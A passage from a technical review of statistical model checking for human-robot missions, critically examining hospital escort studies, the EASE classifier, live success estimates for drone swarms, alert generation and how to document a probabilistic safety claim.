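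The researchers say they chose these rates arbitrarily, for lack of data, and that the study was meant to illustrate the method. Some of the rates are hard to believe. A drop in the success rate from 80% to 25% means that a patient accident causes about two in three otherwise successful missions to fail. A one-in-600 chance of collapse each second for 700 seconds would be enough to cause this drop, but a hospital would use a wheelchair to move a patient with that level of risk.

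The study is much more useful as a guide to what to measure. A hospital planning for the ward emergency should find out how its staff behave close to a robot before it studies the doctor in the race. But the study changed only one profile at a time, so its results can't show what happens when an inattentive patient meets a busy doctor, which is presumably not a rare combination. All 39 analyses took about five hours in total, so it would have been feasible to test some pairs.

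Two further assumptions limit the results. In the model, error rates don't depend on fatigue, apart from the risk of collapse, although Lestingi and colleagues cite evidence that tired people are less reliable. The model also treats every deviation as a human error, never as a faulty sensor reading.

### Estimates beside runs with a real robot

The group's largest comparison with physical runs is in the 2023 framework paper. Lestingi and colleagues sent a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, along the corridors of a university building in Milan. The people it served existed only in a simulator, which exchanged messages with the robot's controller.

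There were three scenarios, all between the same office and the same cupboard:

- The robot leads a young, healthy person to the cupboard.
- An elderly, sick person leads the way and the robot follows.
- The robot is supposed to lead the young person, but starts with a nearly empty battery.

The researchers made 110 runs of the first scenario, 120 of the second and 107 of the third. The 337 runs took about 64 hours, or 11 minutes each, although a successful escort lasts little more than a minute. They spent the rest of the time putting everything back in place and recharging the robot. For each time limit, the researchers counted the runs that had succeeded and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval, as they did for the simulated runs.

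| Scenario | Time limit | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads | 75 s | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 0.950 ± 0.05 |
| | 53 s | 0.859 ± 0.05 | 0.865 ± 0.06 |
| | 50 s | 0.812 ± 0.05 | 0.800 ± 0.07 |
| | 40 s | 0.433 ± 0.05 | 0.500 ± 0.10 |
| | 34 s | 0.239 ± 0.05 | 0.252 ± 0.08 |
| Person leads | 50 s | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 0.950 ± 0.05 |
| | 42 s | 0.826 ± 0.05 | 0.840 ± 0.07 |
| | 38 s | 0.676 ± 0.05 | 0.664 ± 0.09 |
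| | 35 s | 0.409 ± 0.05 | 0.395 ± 0.09 |
| | 33 s | 0.216 ± 0.05 | 0.208 ± 0.07 |
| Low battery | 150 s | 0.000 ± 0.05 | 0.000 ± 0.05 |

In the first scenario, predicted success falls from 0.95 at 75 seconds to 0.24 at 34 seconds, and observed success falls too. The largest gap in the table is at 40 seconds, where the model predicted 0.433 and half of the real runs succeeded. Predictions of other quantities were also close. Predicted battery charge was within about 0.6 percentage points of the measured value in the first two scenarios. The worst prediction of average peak fatigue was 0.176, against 0.162 in the runs.

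With the low battery, all 107 runs failed, as predicted. When its voltage reached the minimum, the robot beeped for a few seconds and then cut the power to its motors. This is the only scenario in which the people couldn't affect the result, because the robot tried to reach its charger before asking anyone to move. It tests the battery model, but the test is easy because the robot needed roughly another minute of charge to get there.

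### How large an error could the comparison miss?

The gap at 40 seconds is 6.7 percentage points. With 395 simulated runs and 110 real ones, a 95% interval for the true difference goes from about −4 to +17 points. The result is therefore compatible with a model that has no error at 40 seconds or one that is off by about 17 points.

The sample size also determines how often the comparison would detect an error of a given size. By the usual normal approximation, when the success probability is near 0.5:

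| True gap between model and reality | Probability that the comparison misses it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 85% |
| 10 points | about half |
| 15 points | 20% |
| 20 points | 4% |

In the example with ten instructions, lowering the compliance probability from 0.95 to 0.92 produces a gap of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points, the researchers would have needed nearly 800 real runs of one scenario, even with unlimited simulation. At 11 minutes per run, that is about 150 hours.

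The number of rows in the table also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All five observations for the first scenario come from the same 110 runs and differ only in the deadline applied to the recorded times. If a few of these runs happened to be unusually fast, they would raise the values in several rows at once.

Still, the agreement is very close, perhaps too close. Of the eight predictions between 0.2 and 0.9, seven are within 1.4 percentage points of the observation, although each prediction has a sampling error with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If each row used fresh simulated runs, even a perfect model would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. We noticed the pattern after looking at the numbers, so it is less surprising than that figure suggests, and it may be luck.

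### Five runs of the longer missions

Lestingi and colleagues also tested three longer missions with doctors and patients, again with the real robot and simulated people. They ran each mission only five times to keep this part of the work short. We calculated the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals in the last column of the table, based on five runs per mission.

| Mission | Time limit | Predicted | Observed | Interval from five runs |
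|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor fetches equipment with the robot | 400 s | 0.933 ± 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.48–1 |
| | 350 s | 0.706 ± 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15–0.95 |
| | 300 s | 0.419 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05–0.85 |
| Robot fetches a kit for the doctor | 520 s | 0.909 ± 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.48–1 |
| | 450 s | 0.597 ± 0.05 | 0.50 | impossible |
| | 400 s | 0.227 ± 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01–0.72 |
| Two doctors and two patients | 1,500 s | 0.920 ± 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.48–1 |
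| | 1,400 s | 0.792 ± 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.28–0.99 |
| | 1,300 s | 0.421 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05–0.85 |

Five runs can't produce a success rate of 0.50, so either the second mission had a different number of runs or the paper contains a misprint. Ten runs would fit all three of its rates.

The researchers left out the intervals because intervals from so few runs would have meant little. They also argue that five runs are too few for the larger gaps in these missions to indicate an inaccurate model. That is fair, but five runs are also too few for the small gaps to show that the model is accurate. At 350 seconds, the interval includes success probabilities as low as 0.15, although values near the predicted 0.706 fit the five runs much better.

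Fatigue is slightly more informative, because each run gives a measurement instead of a yes or no. The frailest patient's peak fatigue averaged 0.66, against a prediction of 0.60. With five runs, the difference could easily be chance, but underestimating fatigue is the dangerous kind of error, and the designers were most worried about this patient.

### Where the simulated people came from

The main weakness of the comparison is the origin of the simulated people, and a larger sample would not have removed it. *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's method for building them, a procedure that translates each automaton into a program. Where one automaton sends a message to another, the corresponding program publishes a message on the robot's network. The simulated patient in the corridor therefore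 follows the same rules as the patient in the statistical analysis, including the coin toss that decides whether they stop.

Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not conclusive proof that the model captures real people, because the programs come directly from the automata. They leave tests with human subjects to future work.

The simulator departed from the model in two ways. It used fatigue rates estimated from public recordings of electrical activity in real muscles, and a researcher could use the keyboard to make a simulated person do something unexpected. The recordings provide some independent evidence about how people tire. The keyboard interventions reflect the judgement of a researcher, who knows how the robot works and is not a patient.

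The comparison tested whether a real robot would drive more slowly than its model, lose messages, drain its battery faster or disrupt the controller. The robot did none of these to any noticeable extent, which is good evidence that the robot, the battery and the orchestrator work as modelled.

But these parts contribute little to the uncertainty about success. Lestingi and colleagues explain that some escorts take 34 seconds and others 75 because the person stops at random on the way. The success probabilities in the table therefore depend mainly on how often and how long people stop, and both sides of the comparison took this from the same model. If real patients stopped twice as often as the model assumes, the table would look the same even though the predictions would be badly wrong for a hospital.

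The 2021 paper describes the opposite arrangement, in which real people interacted with a simulated robot on a screen. This setup includes real human decisions, but a person at a computer doesn't get tired the way someone in a real corridor would, and has little reason to be afraid of the robot.

### Learning a model of people from recordings

In a later experiment, the same group simulated people doing things that the hand-made model of people leaves out. In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi call that model an "underapproximation" of real behaviour. The people in that model only stand and walk. In the experiment, they could also run, carry loads, sit down, or stand in an uncomfortably hot room. Some of these activities are more tiring, so the orchestrator orders more rests and the mission takes longer.

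The researchers used an algorithm, L\*_SHA, to learn a new model from recordings of what people did and how their fatigue changed. L\*_SHA extends L\*, a well-known method for learning simple automata. One part of the program, the learner, builds a candidate model by sending queries to another part, the teacher, which answers them from the recordings.

For example, the learner first queries the teacher about how fatigue develops after a sequence of actions that ends with a person sitting down. The teacher compares the recorded signals with a fixed set of curves and finds that exponential recovery fits best. The learner then queries whether the recovery rates could come from a distribution it has already learned, such as the one for standing. The teacher uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the recorded values are from that distribution. People recover faster when sitting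 than when standing, so the test rejects the match, and the learner adds a new state for sitting with its own distribution. If there are too few recordings to decide, the algorithm pauses until there are more. It stops when the teacher finds no recording that contradicts the model.

The researchers trained the algorithm on 5,407 simulated runs of one doctor–patient mission. Collecting that many runs in a real building would have taken 21 working days without a break. After 37 minutes, the algorithm returned a model with five times as many states as the original.

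They then tested both models on five other missions, in 500 new runs. Three of the missions used a real robot, and the other two were entirely simulated. In these runs a real user controlled the simulated people, and the fatigue signals came from physical trials. The table gives the results for the longest time limit in each mission.

| Test mission | Hand-made model | Learned model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
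| Doctor and patient, 600 s | 95.0% ± 5 | 79.3% ± 5 | 74% |
| Doctor and patient, another mission, 580 s | 95.0% ± 5 | 75.3% ± 5 | 81% |
| Two doctors, two patients, 1,500 s | 93.7% ± 5 | 74.1% ± 5 | 80% |
| Two robots, first outcome of a race, 1,200 s | 95.0% ± 5 | 85.1% ± 5 | 89% |
| Two robots, second outcome, 1,200 s | 91.2% ± 5 | 81.3% ± 5 | 80% |

The hand-made model overestimated the success rate every time, by 6 to 21 percentage points. In the first mission, its 95% interval ran from 90% to 100%, but 74% of the runs succeeded. If the 500 runs were divided equally, the interval for the observed rate is about 64% to 82%, so chance can't explain the gap. The same kind of hand-made model had matched the observations almost perfectly when the simulated people behaved as the model assumed.

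The learned model was within 6 points in all five cases, and it was closer than the hand-made one at every time limit tested. It also predicted peak fatigue better for 11 of 14 people. For the other three, all healthy professionals, the hand-made model underestimated peak fatigue and the learned one overestimated it by slightly more. The better estimates take longer to compute, up to 92 minutes instead of 32.

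The algorithm guarantees only that, when it stops, the model is consistent with the recordings it has processed. This is much weaker than the "sound mathematical guarantees" claimed in the article's summary, that the mission will be on time and preserve people's wellbeing. If none of the 5,407 recordings shows a certain behaviour, that behaviour could still occur in up to one run in 1,800, even among people exactly like those recorded. If an action has few recordings, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may also not detect that it differs from another, so the model merges the two.

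L\*_SHA also doesn't learn how likely each action is. It can learn that people sometimes sit down, but not that they do so in one escort out of ten. Lestingi and colleagues plan to add this ability. Until then, the designer has to supply the compliance probability.

The test missions were new, but the people in them behaved much like those in the training runs, because the researchers wanted comparable conditions. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a richer set of behaviours from recordings, but not that this set matches how people behave in hospitals.

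### What a test with real people would need

The researchers checked their battery model against measurements they had not used to fit it, and the same method would be a good way to check their assumptions about people. They would estimate compliance, stopping habits, walking speed and fatigue rates from one group, then predict the outcomes of missions with a different group. They would have to settle the model and the time limits before the second group starts, because otherwise they could adjust the profiles until the predictions matched the results.

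The number of people matters more than the number of instructions, because one person's responses tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between two responses from the same person is 0.1, a thousand instructions split equally among ten people give about as much information as 92 independent responses. Split equally among a hundred people, they give about as much as 530. The data should also show how much people differ, because an average compliance rate can hide a few people who ignore every instruction.

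Recording only whether each mission succeeded would not be enough, because two errors in the model can cancel. Suppose the model assumes that patients ignore 5% of instructions and lose 20 seconds each time, while real patients ignore 15% and lose 7 seconds. The average delay per instruction is about one second either way, so the model's predictions of average completion time would look accurate. But if the robot told a patient to stop at the top of a staircase, the model would understate the risk of the patient ignoring it by a factor of three. The researchers therefore need to record the response to every instruction, and the time and length of every stop.

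The sensors need checking too. If a position sensor misses 2% of the times a patient obeys, a true compliance of 0.99 looks like 0.97. For ten instructions, that lowers the predicted success probability from 0.90 to 0.74. Video of a sample of the missions would show how often the sensor misses.

The hardest problem is deciding who should take part. Lestingi and colleagues use simulated people partly because hundreds of runs would strain real ones and raise ethical doubts, particularly when the people are ill. Healthy volunteers are easier to recruit, but they may be more attentive than patients and will tire less. A workable compromise might be to test whole missions with volunteers and staff, and to take only short measurements from patients, such as one supervised walk each with a few instructions from the robot. The error study can help to choose the instructions that matter most. These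 tests would still miss the rarest behaviour, but they would replace the arbitrary numbers in the profiles with measured ones, each with its own interval.

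## Covering many team configurations and predicting during a mission

Even with well-measured profiles, an SMC estimate applies to only one configuration: one choice of robot speed, battery charge, patient health and every other factor. If the robot starts with less charge or a different patient, the designer needs a new analysis.

Bersani and colleagues address this problem in their 2023 study of EASE (short for "Exploration, AnalySis, and Explanation"), which uses the hospital mission with one doctor and one patient. They varied seven factors:

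| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Patient's free-will profile | focused, nominal, inattentive |
| Patient's health | healthy, sick, unsteady |
| Patient's age | young, elderly |
| Doctor's starting position, first coordinate | 0–50 m |
| Doctor's starting position, second coordinate | 0–8 m |
| Robot speed | 30–100 cm/s |
| Battery voltage | 11.1–12.4 V |

The patient's three factors give 18 combinations, and using just ten values for each of the other four factors brings the total to 180,000 configurations. One SMC analysis took 436 seconds on average, so analysing all of them one after another would take about two and a half years. Even then, the real robot's speed could fall between two of the chosen values.

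### Training a classifier on SMC results

EASE instead analyses a sample of configurations and trains a classifier to predict the result for the rest. Bersani and colleagues drew two random samples of 500 configurations, with each value of a factor equally likely. For each configuration, Uppaal estimated the success probability with a half-width of 0.05. The 1,000 analyses took about five days of computing in total.

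Each configuration was then labelled a success if the lower end of its interval was above the required probability π, and a failure otherwise. The "failure" label therefore also covers undecided cases, in which the interval contains π. For example, if π is 0.80, an estimate of 0.83 ± 0.05 counts as a failure.

This rule is cautious, but it makes some labels depend on chance. If a configuration's true success probability is 0.05 above π, the lower end of its interval is about equally likely to fall on either side of π. A second analysis of the same configuration could easily give the opposite label, so no classifier could predict these labels reliably.

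The half-width also limits how strict a requirement the method can confirm. With the stopping rule described earlier, the best possible result at these settings is 0.95 ± 0.05, with a lower end of about 0.90. If a hospital required 0.95, the method would label every configuration a failure, however good the mission was. The hospital would need a smaller half-width and therefore many more runs.

Bersani and colleagues used the first sample to compare six kinds of classifier by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the sample into ten parts, trained each classifier on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

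They ranked the classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier gives each configuration a score and predicts success if the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off correctly identifies more of the successes but also mislabels more of the failures as successes. The curve plots the share of successes correctly identified against the share of failures mislabelled, for every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

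| Classifier | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.988 |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 0.985 |
| Random forest | 0.974 |
| Single decision tree | 0.926 |
| Logistic regression | 0.760 |
| Neural network | 0.603 |

They chose the gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its lead over extreme gradient boosting was not statistically significant. The neural network did little better than guessing. Neural networks often do badly on small samples or when inputs have very different ranges. Here, the doctor's position in centimetres ranges over thousands, while the battery voltage ranges over about one unit. A different set-up might have improved the result.

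The ranking may also not hold for other data. In a preliminary test with 1,000 configurations, Bersani and colleagues had found that random forests performed best, with an AUC of 0.87.

The chosen classifier made a prediction in 72 microseconds on average, about six million times faster than an SMC analysis. It used somewhat more memory, 130 MB compared with 81 MB for the analysis.

### How often the classifier is wrong

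Bersani and colleagues then tested the classifier on the second sample, which had played no part in training:

| | Predicted failure | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| SMC label: failure | 294 | 13 |
| SMC label: success | 12 | 182 |

(The counts add up to 501, although the sample had 500 configurations, so one of them is probably off by one.)

The reported false-positive rate of 0.026 and false-negative rate of 0.024 are 13 and 12 divided by all 501 cases. By the usual definitions, the false-positive rate is the share of failing configurations that the classifier passes, which is 13/307, or 4.2%, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful configurations that it rejects, which is 12/194, or 6.2%.

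A hospital about to act on a prediction of success needs to know what share of such predictions are wrong. Here 13 of 195 were wrong, or 6.7% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval about 4% to 11%), which is about two and a half times the reported 0.026.

The 6.7% also depends on how common failing configurations are, and in this sample they made up 61%. If the classifier kept the same error rates for failing and successful configurations, 29% of its predicted successes would be wrong in a ward where 90% of configurations failed, and 0.5% in a ward where 10% failed. In the random sample, which was not meant to resemble a ward, a third of the patients were inattentive and a nearly empty battery was as common as a full one.

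Some of the 13 errors may be harmless, because the "failure" label includes configurations that meet the requirement by a small margin. Others could involve missions that almost never succeed. The counts don't show which errors are which, so a designer who repeats this test should also check the SMC interval for each wrong prediction.

### Explaining a prediction and changing the mission

EASE also shows which factors drive the predictions. For an overall picture, Bersani and colleagues used partial dependence. The program sets one or two factors to fixed values throughout the sample, leaves the others unchanged, and averages the classifier's scores. For the patient's profile and health, the averages were:

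| | Healthy | Sick | Unsteady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Nominal | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Inattentive | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The focused and nominal profiles give almost the same results here, although their compliance probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95. In the earlier example where a patient had to follow ten instructions in a row, this difference changed the success probability by 30 percentage points. In the full mission, the orchestrator can repeat an instruction that the patient ignores, and a short delay may not matter. The labels also don't show any drop in success probability that leaves a configuration above the threshold.

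EASE explains a single prediction using LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the configuration, collects the classifier's predictions for them, and fits a simple weighted model to the results. The weights indicate how much each factor pushes the prediction towards success or failure.

Bersani and colleagues tried this on a mission with an elderly, healthy patient with the nominal profile, a battery at 12.2 volts, and a robot moving at 40 cm/s. The predicted probability of success was 0.028, and LIME identified the low speed as the main reason. When they changed only the speed, to 85 cm/s, the prediction rose to 0.969.

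They checked both configurations with SMC. The interval for the probability of mission success was 0 to 0.10 at the lower speed and 0.87 to 0.97 at the higher one. The gap between the intervals is 77 percentage points, so in the model the higher speed clearly makes the mission much more likely to succeed.

The classifier's predictions and the SMC intervals estimate different probabilities, although Bersani and colleagues describe them as consistent. The classifier was trained on labels, so its score estimates the probability that a configuration gets the "success" label. SMC estimates the probability that one run of the mission succeeds. If π is 0.70 and a configuration's true success probability is 0.80, a good classifier should give it a score near 1. An operator who took that score as the mission's chance of success would be much too confident.

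The average score peaked at robot speeds between 75 and 85 cm/s and fell at higher speeds, perhaps because a fast robot gets too far ahead of the patient and has to wait. The study has no data below 30 cm/s, so its classifier would be unreliable for the robot in the group's study of human errors, which moved at 26 cm/s.

### What a prediction doesn't guarantee

With a sound method, SMC guarantees a coverage of at least 95% for each configuration the designer analyses. A classifier gives no such guarantee for an individual configuration, because its measured error rate is an average over configurations drawn in the same way as the test sample. It may get a particular configuration wrong every time, however often the prediction is repeated.

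Searching for the best configuration makes this worse, because the search tends to select configurations that the classifier rates too highly. *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming* (Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaptEASE, the successor to EASE. When a mission looks likely to go badly, AdaptEASE uses the classifier to choose a change that balances the robot's performance against people's comfort. The team optimised 1,000 configurations and then checked them with SMC, which confirmed an improvement in 75% of them. A designer who relied on the predictions alone would therefore have accepted 250 improvements that SMC didn't confirm. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the error rates of EASE, because it concerns improvement rather than a fixed threshold.

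Bersani and colleagues recommend using the classifier to find promising configurations and then checking those with SMC. This restores the guarantee for each configuration checked, because the SMC interval doesn't depend on the classifier being right. Configurations that the classifier wrongly rejects go unchecked, but the only harm is that the hospital misses some good options.

During a mission, the program has to act on a prediction at once, while SMC checks it in the background and may not finish before the mission ends. The check usually comes too late to protect the patient, but its result can improve later predictions. In *Verify, Augment, Improve*, Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues (2026) use a slower, more accurate model to check the program's changes. When the classifier (or a similar predictor) was wrong, they generate more training examples near the error and retrain it. They report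 average gains of 6.89% and 10.88% in two test systems.

Benecchi and colleagues regard a false prediction of success as the more serious error, because the robot might run out of charge and leave a patient unattended. However, their check starts only after the program has changed something. If the predictor wrongly expects a mission to succeed as it is, the program has no reason to change anything, so the prediction is never checked.

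Conformal prediction is another way to get some guarantee. Suppose a program predicts the success probability itself, and the designer sets aside 199 configurations with accurate values available. The designer sorts the prediction errors by size and takes the 190th smallest, say 0.08. For a new configuration drawn in the same way, the accurate value then has at least a 95% probability of lying within 0.08 of the prediction. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) applies this method to learned substitutes for a model checker, and also uses it to reject predictions that look unreliable.

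The 95% is still an average over configurations, and it holds only if the new case is exchangeable with those set aside, a condition that *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) states explicitly. Roughly, this means that nothing about how the new case arose makes it different from the others. A configuration that an optimiser picked for its high score doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a patient from a ward whose patients are very different from those in the set-aside cases.

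### Making many claims at once

Even without a classifier, a designer who analyses 1,000 configurations has to allow for errors adding up. If each configuration has a sound 95% confidence interval, up to 50 of the intervals can be expected to miss the true value.

Fifty wrong intervals would do little harm when training a classifier, and many of them wouldn't change a label. They matter if the designer claims that every configuration on a list meets the requirement, or picks the best one from the list.

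As with sampled schedulers, the designer can keep the joint error probability at 5% by dividing it equally among the intervals, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves the result for several requirements on one system, and the same argument works for several configurations. With m intervals and n runs for each, the half-width from the Okamoto bound becomes

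ε = √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)).

For a half-width of 0.05 and a joint error probability of 5%, this gives:

| Number of intervals | Runs for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 10 | 1,199 |
| 100 | 1,659 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 |

The number of runs needed per configuration rises slowly as configurations are added, but 1,000 configurations still take 2.12 million runs in total. The correction also works when the analyses are not independent, for example because the simulator used the same random numbers for all of them.

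A designer who wants to recommend only five configurations needs far fewer runs. They can choose the five using the classifier or rough SMC estimates, then make fresh runs for those five alone, as they would for the best of many schedulers. Each interval then gets an error probability of 1%, which takes 1,060 runs per configuration, or 5,300 in total.

### Estimating success between the tested configurations

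Neither approach gives an interval for a configuration the designer hasn't simulated. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021) points out that estimates at a set of parameter values give no rigorous way to estimate the success probability at a nearby value. A designer who has analysed speeds of 60 and 70 cm/s needs a further assumption to say anything about 65 cm/s.

Smoothed model checking assumes that the probability of success changes smoothly with the parameters. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) introduced the method and proved that this assumption holds for such chains under mild conditions. The designer makes a few runs at each of many speeds, say 20 runs at each of 40 speeds, and fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, to the results. Twenty runs alone would give only a rough estimate at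 one speed, but the fit also uses the runs at neighbouring speeds. The result is a curve that estimates the probability of success at all speeds, with a band of uncertainty around it.

*Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (2022) motivates this approach by pointing out that ordinary SMC would need too many evaluations to cover the whole parameter space. The approach uses the number of successful runs at each point, so it keeps information that a pass/fail label discards. A hospital could also change π without retraining.

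However, the band is a Bayesian result, so it depends on how smooth the designer expects the curve to be. The chance of success in the hospital missions can change abruptly, for example where the battery holds just enough charge for the robot to reach its charger. If the prior assumes a gentle slope, the fitted curve may be wrong near that point and its band too narrow, so the designer should make ordinary runs wherever a sudden change seems likely.

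### Running SMC during the mission

Predictions during a mission can come from either a classifier trained in advance or live SMC, which starts every simulation from the current situation. Live SMC estimates the probability that the mission will succeed, given the services already completed, the remaining charge and the time left.

This difference also matters for classifiers. EASE, as tested, has no factor for how much of the mission is complete, so it can't distinguish a patient who has just arrived from one who is almost at the doctor's office. Benecchi and colleagues include mission progress and the time limit among the 16 factors in their hospital example.

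Live SMC is usually too slow for the hospital model. Analyses in the EASE study took 436 seconds on average, and Benecchi and colleagues consider time limits of 250 to 700 seconds. Simpler models can be much faster to analyze.

In *Successful Swarms* (2023), Gu, Hunt and colleagues used live SMC to help a human operator supervise a group of delivery drones. (This is not the Gu who studied the quarry.) They worked with a simulator called HARIS and built two continuous-time Markov chain models, in which the system jumps between separate states at random times.

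The first model covers one drone with one parcel. The battery has four levels, and the area around the base consists of seven rings, each with a failure rate for collisions and other hazards. The drone moves from ring to ring while its battery drains. This model has at most 113 states, so Gu and colleagues computed the success probabilities exactly in advance and stored them in a table.

The second model covers the whole mission, including every drone, every outstanding delivery, and the rule that assigns the nearest deliveries first. With five deliveries in the innermost ring, it has about 1,100 states for one drone and 12 billion for five drones. A program reads the current situation from the simulator, builds the matching model, and passes it to PRISM for SMC. The operator sees the chances of completing the current deliveries and the whole mission, shown in colours from green to red.

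Gu and colleagues tested the accuracy of the live estimates against exact answers for one to four drones, running 100 SMC analyses for each team size. The worst estimate was within 2% of the exact value. For four drones, SMC took less than a second, while exact checking took almost three days. With five drones, the exact checker ran out of memory.

The sampling error was small, but both methods used the same model, so the comparison gives no evidence about real drones. The test may also have been easy, since the published plot covers only success probabilities between 0.90 and 1. By our rough calculation, with about 1,000 runs per analysis, the largest error across 100 analyses would be about 2 percentage points if the true success probability is 0.95, and about 4 points if it is near 0.5.

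The operator can also ask what would happen if they added or removed a drone, switched off recharging or used faster drones. Gu and colleagues show how success and battery use change as faster drones replace ordinary ones in a group of five. These comparisons are probably the most useful part of the system, because an operator who sees only a falling percentage still has to work out how to respond.

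Neither model includes the operator's behaviour. The estimate assumes the mission continues under the current settings, so it is out of date as soon as the operator changes them. Gu and colleagues had not yet tested whether operators find the display useful or make better decisions with it.

### Turning simulations into alerts

A supervisor who watches many robots may not notice a changing percentage, so a program can raise an alert instead. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta) proposes this for disaster relief, where robots often work beyond the range of communication. When a robot returns with new information, the program simulates the rest of the mission many times from the latest known situation. It issues an alert if the share of runs with an unwanted event reaches a threshold the supervisor has set.

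One such event is a robot missing a scheduled meeting because it has stopped to rescue another robot. Breakdowns are uncommon, and ordinary sampling might produce very few relevant runs, so the program simulates chosen breakdowns and weights each result by the probability of the breakdown. If a breakdown has probability 0.02 and leads to a missed meeting in 40% of the runs that start with it, it adds 0.008 to the estimated probability of a missed meeting. In the published test, once the supervisors knew that a robot had broken down, this estimate ranged from 0 to 0.41, depending on where and when the robot broke down.

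Some alerts can be issued without estimating probabilities. A robot that is 900 metres from the meeting point and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s needs at least ten minutes to get there, so it will certainly be late if the meeting is in eight. Al-Hussaini and colleagues use this kind of reasoning when the simulations suggest that an event is impossible. It is more reliable than simulation because it doesn't depend on estimated failure rates.

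Their formula for a missed meeting shows how easy it is to misstate a property, though. They intend an alert when two robots are never together at the meeting point during the agreed period. The printed formula is true if the robots are apart or elsewhere at any single moment in the period. If they arrived a second late but then met for most of the period, the supervisor would still get an alert, even though the meeting succeeded. The correct formula replaces "at some moment" with "at every moment".

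The results are preliminary and come from the team's own simulator. As with the drones, the published work doesn't test whether the alerts help supervisors.

### What a deadline does to the half-width

Before a mission, the designer can choose the half-width and wait for the answer. During one, the time available determines the number of runs, and the half-width follows from that. With T seconds of computing on k processors and c seconds per run, there is time for about kT/c runs, and the Okamoto bound gives

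ε = √(c · ln(2/δ)/(2kT)).

The short hospital escort took about 0.65 seconds per run. On one processor, at 95% confidence, a deadline has this effect:

| Time for the answer | Runs | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15 | 0.35 |
| 1 min | 92 | 0.14 |
| 2 min | 184 | 0.10 |
| 8 min | 738 | 0.05 |

A Clopper–Pearson interval would be about a quarter narrower, but an estimate computed in ten seconds would still be almost useless. Using fifty processors would reduce the interval's half-width to just under 0.05. Waiting longer is less attractive because the team keeps moving, so an estimate that takes two minutes describes the situation as it was two minutes earlier.

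Stopping the simulations when computing time runs out can also bias the estimate. A successful run ends when the last service is complete, but an unsuccessful one continues until the mission's time limit, so unsuccessful runs usually take longer to simulate. Suppose 50 processors each start one run, and successful runs take 0.4 seconds while unsuccessful ones take 0.8. If the program stops after 0.5 seconds and counts only the finished runs, it will report 100% success whatever the true probability. The designer can avoid this by fixing in advance a number of runs that the computer can comfortably finish in time. If some are still unfinished at the deadline, the program can cautiously count them as unsuccessful.

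Frequent updates again make it more likely that at least one interval misses the true value. In a 400-second mission with a new estimate every ten seconds, the operator sees 40 intervals, and at 95% confidence up to two of them can be expected to miss. If any one of them can trigger an alert, false alarms add up over a shift. To keep the probability of any miss during the mission to at most 5%, each update needs 1,476 runs for a half-width of 0.05, twice as many as a single estimate. At 0.65 seconds per run, finishing them within ten seconds requires about 96 processors.

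## Using an estimate in a safety argument

A hospital's safety committee has weeks to judge an estimate, while an operator watching a screen has seconds. But the committee can check it only if the designer writes down what the estimate depends on.

### A claim that others can check

Here is one way to write the claim for the short escort, in which a robot leads a young, healthy person from an office to a cupboard. The version number, counts and conditions of use are invented, but the rest follows the published hospital studies.

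| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the model, the escort arrives within 50 seconds with a probability between 0.77 and 0.85 |
| Model | Escort model, version 3.2, archived with the Uppaal version and settings |
| Robot parameters | Speed and acceleration from the manufacturer; battery curve fitted to three measured discharge cycles and checked on a fourth |
| Human parameters | Form of the fatigue distribution from published experiments; stopping and compliance probabilities chosen by the designers, with no measurements |
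| Property | Person and robot both reach the cupboard within 50 s; the person's fatigue plays no part |
| Open choices | Fixed orchestrator rules for the robot; Uppaal's default distributions for any remaining delays |
| Method | Two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, number of runs fixed in advance |
| Runs | 410, of which 333 succeeded |
| Physical tests | Real robot with simulated people; no tests with real people |
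| Conditions of use | Healthy adults who walk unaided; this corridor, free of obstacles; void after any change to the robot's software or the floor plan |

Another team can now rerun the model. With 410 fresh runs, their share of successes should usually be within about five percentage points of 0.81. A much larger gap would suggest that they are using a different version of the model or different settings.

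If the designer reports only that "the mission is verified at 95%", many readers would take 95% for the success rate, but about one simulated escort in five arrived late. "Verified" also usually means that a property holds in every possible run, but here 77 runs violated it.

The short version also leaves out the time limit, and the estimate means little without it. Readers can't tell that the "95%" might come from 29 runs and a stopping rule with coverage below 95%. Without the parameter sources, the committee can't see that the designers measured the battery but guessed how often people stop. Someone may also apply the result to elderly patients, because the conditions of use are missing.

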